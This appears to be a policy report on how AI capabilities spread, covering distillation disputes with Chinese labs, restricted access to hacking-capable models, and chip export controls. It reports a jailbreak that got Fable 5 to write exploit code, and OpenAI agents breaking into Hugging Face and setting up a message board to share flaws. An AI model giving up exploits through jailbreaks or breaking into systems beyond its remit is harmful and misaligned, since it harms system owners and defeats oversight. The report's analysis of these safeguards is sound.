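None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's request for comment. A Moonshot employee had answered the July accusation, which included a claim that Kimi K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The employee joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 had become public only about two weeks before K3. The timing is a good reason to doubt the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't address the older Claude models in the September advisory.

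Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, since American companies use distillation too. It had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

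There is some support for this. Fortune reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to build on, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to get them. Beijing's comparison doesn't address the main American complaint, which is about how the Chinese companies got access.

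In private, Chinese officials were slightly more conciliatory. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

The agencies also suggested that American companies secretly give worse answers to users they suspect of distillation. If the companies do this, some ordinary customers will get worse answers without knowing why, and the defense against copying will restrict access to AI.

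### How much of the narrowing gap does distillation explain?

The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan also thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, and points to original research that American scientists recognize.

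How much spying and hacking spread AI depends partly on how developers train models. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, then usually studies worked examples of good answers. Next it practices on problems with checkable solutions, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Nathan Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, mainly supplies the worked examples. These help most when a model enters a new field. As developers put more effort into the practice stage, copied examples account for less of the final performance.

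Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model without any worked examples. That model was less efficient to train and behaved somewhat oddly, but it showed that a lab can train a reasoning model without learning from another model's answers. Millidge also argues that Chinese companies could pay experts to write examples, as American companies do, but that distillation is much cheaper. His company, Zyphra, uses distillation, so he knows the process but is not a neutral observer.

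The known volumes are large enough to have mattered in the worked-example stage. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had made 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. Lambert says that a typical set of worked examples contains about a million prompts, so Moonshot had roughly three times that many. DeepSeek's share was so small that Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicted it would have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

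These figures count questions and answers, not how much the models improved. Measuring the improvement would require comparing the same model trained with and without the distilled examples. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, the effect on Chinese models may provide a rough test. They should fall further behind if Washington is right. However, the United States also announced tighter chip restrictions in November 2026, so a wider gap could have either cause.

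For now, Lambert and Millidge have the better argument, because they explain where distillation helps and why it still leaves so much work to do. The published accounts don't contain the evidence needed to support the official's claim that distillation is the main reason.

### How cyber weapons spread through use

A cyber weapon is a program that breaks into computers or damages them, usually through a flaw that their owners haven't fixed. An attack can leave behind code or network traffic that the victim can study and reuse. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, possibly after reconstructing them from an American attack.

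EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, spread much further because someone stole it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

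NotPetya followed in June. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. It looked like another ransomware attack, but victims had no way to recover their files. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The damage spread far beyond Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and a White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. EternalBlue had belonged to one of the world's most capable spy agencies. Within three months, two of that agency's adversaries had used it, although a fix had been available the whole time.

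An AI hacking tool would probably leak less through use, because its operator can run the model on a server at home and send only commands to the victim's computer. The victim might recover those commands and learn about the flaw they exploit, as the Chinese group may have done in 2016, but wouldn't get the model that found it. If the model were small enough to travel inside the malicious program, however, the victim would have a copy.

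Stealing the model itself could do more lasting harm than the theft of EternalBlue did. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) that a cyber weapon works well only until defenders learn of it and fix the flaw. Fixing one flaw wouldn't disable a model that can look for others. Some developers limit access to their best hacking models for this reason, but that doesn't help if someone steals the weights.

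Defenders could use a leaked model too. Oesch and colleagues trained attacking and defending AI agents against each other in a simulated network, and each learned to adapt to the other's improvements. They warn that organizations without the money or knowledge to update their defenses could still fall behind. Similarly, WannaCry did so much damage because many of its victims hadn't installed a free fix.

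### What theft adds to lawful release

Most users of AI have little reason to steal a frontier model, because they can legally download one that is nearly as good. In April 2026, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, were several months or more behind American ones. In July, Kimi K3 came third on one independent index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to scaling01. American companies also use such models. The programming startup Cursor built one of its coding agents using Kimi.

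The value of stolen weights depends on how long the thief would otherwise have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model. Suppose such a model appears six months after the release of a new American model. A thief who takes the American model one month after its release gains five months. A thief who takes it as soon as it is finished, three months before release, gains nine. Those months could matter a great deal to a spy agency looking for flaws in a rival's networks, or to a laboratory that wants to use the model for AI research. They would matter much less to a drug cartel or a small country's army, which may need years to make good use of the models it can already download.

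Lawful release can also spread distilled skills further. If a Chinese company distills a skill from Claude and publishes the weights of the resulting model, everyone gets some of that skill, including other American companies. This would end if China kept its best models to itself. Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If they did so, countries that now rely on free Chinese models would wait longer for each new capability, and stolen weights would become more valuable to them.

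## Do fears of AI-assisted hacking limit who gets the strongest models?

Since early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reserved their models' strongest hacking skills for users they vet. These limits delay the spread of such skills more than they prevent it. Public versions of the American models usually followed within weeks, with hacking requests blocked. A Chinese model that anyone can download may have matched the first restricted model after about seven months. The benefit of the delay depends on how much software people repair in the meantime.

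### Why one skill serves both sides

To repair a flaw in a program, someone first has to find it, and often has to prove that it matters by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or break in. Attackers also find flaws and write exploits, so a developer can't easily teach a model to repair software without also teaching it to attack software.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. A year earlier, Oesch and colleagues had thought a single AI agent able to replace a skilled person in this field was probably at least a decade away.

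Anthropic gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before other developers built a similar model. A spy agency with the same model might instead keep the flaws secret for its own use, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue.

### Does AI favor attack or defense?

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considered how better AI would change each. Lohn found no single answer to which side AI would favor. For example, attackers need only one success, and this advantage grows as AI reduces the effort each attempt takes. But an intruder often has to get through several layers of defense, each of which gives the defender another chance to stop the attack. A bank may have many such layers, while a small firm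 with one outdated server may have none.

Defenders can watch their own networks and search their software for flaws before releasing it, but they also have to keep their systems running. A hospital has to test an update that might stop its scanners from working, while an attacker whose program fails can try again. So AI helps defenders much less if it speeds up the search for flaws but not the testing and installation of fixes.

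Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Attackers find each with probability a, defenders find each with probability d, and defenders fix a share r of what they find in time. If the two groups search independently, attackers can use 100 × a × (1 − d × r) flaws on average. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | Attackers find | Defenders find | Share fixed in time | Flaws left to attackers |
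| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both have weak AI | 10% | 10% | All | 9 |
| Both have moderate AI | 50% | 50% | All | 25 |
| Both have strong AI | 90% | 90% | All | 9 |
| Both have strong AI, slow repairs | 90% | 90% | A quarter | 70 |
| Only defenders have strong AI, slow repairs | 10% | 90% | A quarter | 8 |

Better AI on both sides first weakens security and then improves it, provided that defenders fix the flaws they find. Restricted access temporarily maintains the situation in the last row. Once attackers catch up, they can use from 9 to 70 flaws, depending on how many the defenders have fixed by then. In practice, two sides with similar models probably find many of the same flaws, which makes early repairs more valuable than the formula implies.

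### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. In June, it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including many in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

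On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to the vetted partners. Fable 5 gave the public access to the strongest model, but with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to block dangerous hacking work.

Since October 6, anyone who does security work has been able to apply for access to a Mythos-class model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Individual researchers have to show photo identification and can join only the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious programs. The middle tier allows professional testing teams to develop exploits. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers, and allows at most 25 users per organization.

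OpenAI started its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February and later expanded it under the name Daybreak. The program's two tiers gave very different results in a test reported in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of a set of advanced hacking requests. The lower tier provides the same model without the outer safeguards, but it completed only 2 percent because the model itself still refused most of the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is in the upper tier, completed 95 percent.

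In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against misuse, which let the company offer Astra to the public. OpenAI limited access to the most powerful hacking skills to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

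Google was the least open about its choices. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reported that Google didn't publish its selection criteria when it announced the model in July for governments and "trusted partners." *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reported that Google had more than 650 partners and a newer model by September. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says partners may give access only to their security staff and can't share or resell that access.

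Vetting users doesn't remove every danger. In August, OpenAI was still investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two employees said the agents had set up a message board to exchange information about flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### When Washington intervened

The American government has also restricted who gets these models. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationalities. The order was separate from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

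The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could exploit the same flaw, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order kept foreigners from doing something they could already do with other models. In the government's defense, Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and officials couldn't know whether someone would soon find a worse jailbreak.

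The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government. Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests from ordinary users.

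OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. In late June, the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 before release, the first such request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied OpenAI had needed permission, but only about 20 companies approved by the government had access from June 26 until the public release on July 9.

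The government now also helps Anthropic review every application for its top tier. Companies vet governments too. When OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to American agencies in April, it put them through the same checks as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders had to race attackers to fix PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers had audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were out, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according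 to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

PHP's developers released the fixes on October 21. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

That is encouraging, but it covers only five days, and WannaCry struck about two months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. The decoys also show that attackers had a working exploit within five days of the fix, so a website that waited a week to update was at real risk. The case supports letting defenders search for flaws first, but it is weaker evidence for restricting models, because researchers can also audit software with public models.

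### Who the limits leave out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced hacking tools for defense. By early June it had given access to about 200, or at most 0.1 percent. AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Their choices could also distort competition, since a security firm with access to Mythos can offer customers something that a rival without it can't.

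Outsiders still benefit when insiders fix shared software. A clinic in Kenya that runs Windows gets Microsoft's repairs without applying for access. But the early partners are unlikely to check software that a small country's tax office wrote for itself. Information about flaws can also stay inside the group. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to contracts that stop organizations from warning others. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened its rules so that partners could share important findings outside the program.

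Other measures reduce the disadvantage for small organizations. OpenAI is offering local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others $1 billion in subsidized access over six months, according to its *Daybreak*. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who receives only a suggested repair can't ask the model for an exploit. This seems the most promising way to widen access, because it separates defensive from offensive use better than vetting does.

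Even the organizations with access struggle to use the time they gain. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. OpenAI's work with open-source projects had produced 1,885 findings and 458 accepted repairs, or 24 percent of the findings. Some findings were probably mistaken or still waiting for review, so the repair rate for real flaws may be higher. If it isn't, these projects are close to the "slow repairs" rows in the table above.

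### How long before an open-weight model catches up?

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October, less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

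Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which suggests that Moonshot would have had to weaken those skills in its own model as well. Moonshot published its model's weights on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can now retrain it on the missing material.

The following dates give a rough idea of how long the first limit lasted.

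| Event in 2026 | Days after Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- |
| June 9: the public gets Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked | 63 |
| September 3: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 149 |
| October 6: individuals and small security teams can apply for a Mythos-class model | 182 |
| November 4: anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was, the limit on access lasted just under seven months. If it isn't, the limit has already lasted eight months. Moonshot's test score doesn't show which is true without a score for Mythos Preview on the same test. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the limit would end by June 2027. A reasonable estimate is therefore 7 to 14 months, though it is based on a single case.

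Anthropic can keep a lead even after each limit expires, because its restricted models keep improving. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the score on a test of rediscovering known flaws rose from 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 to 89.6 percent for its successor. But an attacker doesn't need the best model to break into an unpatched system.

Defenders also got very different amounts of time. If the two models are comparable, the first 50 organizations had about 30 weeks with Mythos Preview or its successors before attackers could download an equivalent, while a small security team that applied on the first possible day in October had about four weeks.

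## Do chip controls, sanctions and threats to chip supply hold AI back?

American export controls have left Chinese companies short of computing power, but the best Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. Sanctions have held Russia back much more, although its weapons still contain Western chips. A war over Taiwan could do more damage than either, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

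### How military rivalry became a limit on trade

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips, and it refused most applications. The bureau said China was using such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and to make military decisions faster and more accurate. The rule covered the whole country because a chip bought for a shopping website can end up in an army laboratory. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary of the next round of rules by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, also calls the chips "critical for military advantage."

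Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to stay within the limits. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted such chips with a new test based mainly on processing power. American policy has since changed direction several times.

| Date | Decision | Result |
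| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First controls on chips and chipmaking machines | China loses access to the A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | New performance test; licenses for Chinese-owned companies abroad | China loses the A800 and H800 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Legal sales of better chips become possible |
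| November 2026 | Licenses for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies | Too early to measure |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) lets a seller send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers. It also requires an American laboratory to test samples from each shipment and the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Officials don't seem to have treated license reviews as an obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

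### The rules in December 2026

China can apply to buy H200s, but the United States refuses licenses for better chips by default. The same applies to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance from May 31 confirming that a seller needs a license even when the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country.

Until November, a Chinese company could avoid these limits by renting chips it was not allowed to own. The bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer.

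The new rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows the center will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. That is plenty for a university or a small company, but developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. Data centers that work together as one system count as one, so a Chinese customer can't avoid the rule by renting 700 chips in each of ten linked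 buildings.

The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes to China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The recommendation systems of online shops and social networks are also exempt, which may be hard to police because the same chips can run video recommendations or train a language model. The rule aims to make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models," as quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. SI stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI.

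According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The bureau normally writes its own rules, so this suggests the White House wanted a stricter rule than did the officials who had been rushing H200 licenses through. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including its planned export control on model weights.

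Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, but some companies acted sooner. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused related loans, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

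### China's countermeasures

China's strongest countermeasure has been to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that go into electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines most of the world's supply. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, argues that these export limits frightened the Trump administration into easing its technology policy. In November 2025, after a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended a rule that would have extended US restrictions to companies linked to those already blacklisted. If Bresnick is right, China gained better access to American technology by limiting its rare earth exports.

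China's foreign ministry first responded to the November 2026 rule by objecting that it interferes with China's trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state. Two days later, a summit between Trump, Xi and Putin produced no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

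In August 2026, China tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). It was responding to measures by American communications and security agencies, not to chip controls. The export controls may still matter for military AI, because the United States is trying to build many more cheap drones and China makes a large share of the world's drone parts.

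### How short of computing power is China?

Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will reportedly make only 750,000 units of its newest chip in 2026. Bresnick estimates that this is less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors produce. Other Chinese companies make AI chips, but China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing them, so its factories use older machines and an inefficient process.

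Chinese developers have alternatives to chips made at home. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on American chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, of selling Chinese companies remote access.

Since the United States began to allow H200 sales, Beijing has also restricted imports of the chips. It let in the first H200s in August 2026, for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China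 withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the withheld approval to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, even though Chinese companies want the chips.

The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia's accounts don't easily support it. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those sales had covered the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of the chips arrived earlier or by other routes, or the figure is too high. Nvidia doesn't expect the trade to recover soon. It left Chinese data center sales out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

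Smugglers may have supplied more chips to China than legal sellers have. Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

Part of their evidence is public trade data. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships its exports. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China. Many are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each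 on average, a price that only AI servers reach. They are unlikely to be licensed H200s, since the January rule eased controls only on exports directly from the United States.

These records show at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, or between a fifth and a third of the firm's estimated total. The rest of the estimate depends on private data, some of which SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. There is good evidence of smuggling on a very large scale, but the exact amount is uncertain.

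The best Chinese models remain close behind American ones despite the shortage, but that doesn't mean the controls failed. Better methods, rented chips and distillation make up for missing hardware, and a company can build one excellent model without enough chips to serve hundreds of millions of users. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had no reason to praise American policy, so his remark is better evidence than most official claims that the controls worked.

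### What the Chinese army tried to buy

The military argument for the controls assumes that China's army wants advanced American chips. CSET tested this by examining thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the army tells suppliers what it wants. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) presents these requests as evidence for restricting sales.

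The army asked for AI in almost every area. Bresnick lists software for recognizing targets, drone swarms that coordinate their attacks, algorithms for targeting satellites, and underwater sensors that could track American submarines. The army also wanted software to help commanders plan and make decisions, perhaps because Chinese strategists worry that its officers are inexperienced. Many contracts were small and had short deadlines, which suggests that the army was trying many ideas cheaply to see which worked.

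Some requests named American chips, including ones under export controls. Bresnick found no sign that American companies supplied them and thinks other distributors probably did. The army can also benefit indirectly by using Chinese models trained on American chips. Its procurement documents repeatedly mention DeepSeek, though many of these mentions probably came after the study's sample, since the company became famous in January 2025.

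Requests show what the army wanted, but not what it received or whether the technology worked. The most secret projects presumably don't appear in public documents. Bresnick also concedes that many uses of computer vision don't need advanced chips, so stricter controls wouldn't hold back all of China's military AI. They would mainly affect work that combines data from many sensors or runs large language models.

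### Western chips in Russian weapons

Western governments banned sales of advanced chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August, RUSI reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made parts, most of them from American companies, in 27 Russian military systems. The parts were mainly ordinary chips also used in household appliances and industrial machines.

Parts kept reaching Russia through intermediaries after sanctions were imposed. A manufacturer sells chips legally to a distributor, which sells them to a trading company in a place such as Hong Kong, Turkey or Central Asia, which then ships them to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia's imports of goods important for making weapons were only 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Russian companies probably paid more for each part, so the quantity may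 have fallen further. The Lancet drone's Nvidia module also reached Russia despite the sanctions.

Sanctions did limit Russia's supply of advanced processors for large computers. Russian companies had designed their own processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make the most advanced versions. TSMC stopped in 2022, and Russia has no factory that can replace it. Russia's language models are weak by international standards, and Yandex built one of the best of them, YandexGPT 5 Pro, starting from the weights of a Chinese open-weight model. Chip sanctions could not prevent that, because the weights are free to download.

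### Are large computers easier to restrict than small parts?

Russia's experience suggests that controls affect supercomputers more than drones. Each drone needs only one module, so ten thousand smuggled modules are enough for ten thousand drones. The same number of smuggled A100s would more than triple the number in Yandex's three supercomputers, but would be only 2 percent of the AI chips that Microsoft bought in 2024. If smuggling added $500 to the cost of a module, a drone worth tens of thousands of dollars would barely become more expensive, but an extra $10,000 per chip would add $1 billion to the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster.

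But Russia is a poor test on its own. It was already behind in AI before 2022, has less money than China or the United States, and lost many engineers because of the war. Its large models might be weak even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

China is a useful second case because it has the money and the engineers. Smugglers brought in hundreds of thousands of AI chips, if SemiAnalysis's estimate is even half right. That should have been very difficult if size were all that mattered. Chinese companies could also rent large computers abroad, whereas a drone has to carry its chip. In this respect, large computers were easier to obtain than small parts until the November rule.

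The pattern also holds within each country. Russia keeps building drones but has weak large models. China's army can do much of its target recognition without advanced chips, but its developers complain that they have too few for training. Comparing two uses of AI in the same country removes some of the differences in wealth and talent, though large models also need more engineers and electricity than drones do. The most likely explanation is that controls hurt when a project needs more chips than smugglers can deliver. Almost any smuggler can meet a drone maker's needs, but even a million chips may be too few for a frontier laboratory a year later, because its rivals keep buying more.

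### Do controls make China self-sufficient sooner?

Controls may give Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies can't buy. Before 2022, Chinese companies had good reasons to choose Nvidia over Huawei, because Nvidia's chips were faster and their engineers already knew its software. Once they couldn't rely on getting Nvidia's best chips, they had to buy Huawei's and report the faults, and Huawei could use the income and the complaints to improve its product. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The Chinese startup Zhipu has since released a model it trained on domestic chips.

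Bresnick replies that China began trying to replace foreign chips more than a decade ago and would continue whatever the United States did. Beijing knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so a temporary relaxation of export controls doesn't reassure it. It has told data centers to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to get half of their tools at home. In the meantime, it would like selected companies to keep using American chips for the most demanding research. On this view, selling chips to China helps it now without reducing its efforts to become independent.

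The chips waiting in Hong Kong support Bresnick's argument. When Washington allowed sales, Beijing limited them to protect its own industry, so relaxing the controls did not restore China's dependence. His argument is weaker for earlier years, because government money alone had not led many Chinese companies to give up Nvidia.

Both sides can be right over different periods. Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of computing a year and make 10 itself, with domestic production growing by 30 percent a year. Suppose also that controls would cut imports to 30 units but raise that growth to 60 percent.

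| Year | New computing without controls | New computing with controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110 | 40 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 |
| 5 | 129 | 96 |
| 6 | 137 | 135 |
| 7 | 148 | 198 |
| 8 | 163 | 298 |

Under the controls, China gets less computing each year than it would have without them, until faster growth at home outweighs the lost imports in the seventh year. Its cumulative total doesn't overtake what it would have been without controls until the ninth year. If the most important advances in AI come before then, the controls achieve their purpose even though they speed up China's chip industry. If the controls don't affect growth at home, as Bresnick argues, China gets 70 units less every year.

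The outcome also depends on which exports the US restricts. Limiting chip sales to China helps Huawei find customers, but blocking sales of chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can produce. The argument that controls backfire is therefore much stronger for chips than for machines.

### Neon, helium and gas in wartime

A war can disrupt chipmaking without anyone intending to restrict AI. Before 2022, Ukraine purified about half of the world's chipmaking neon, a gas used in the lasers that print many kinds of chips. Its two main producers stopped work after Russia invaded, and the price of neon rose steeply. Chip factories kept running because they had stocks, recycled more neon and found other suppliers.

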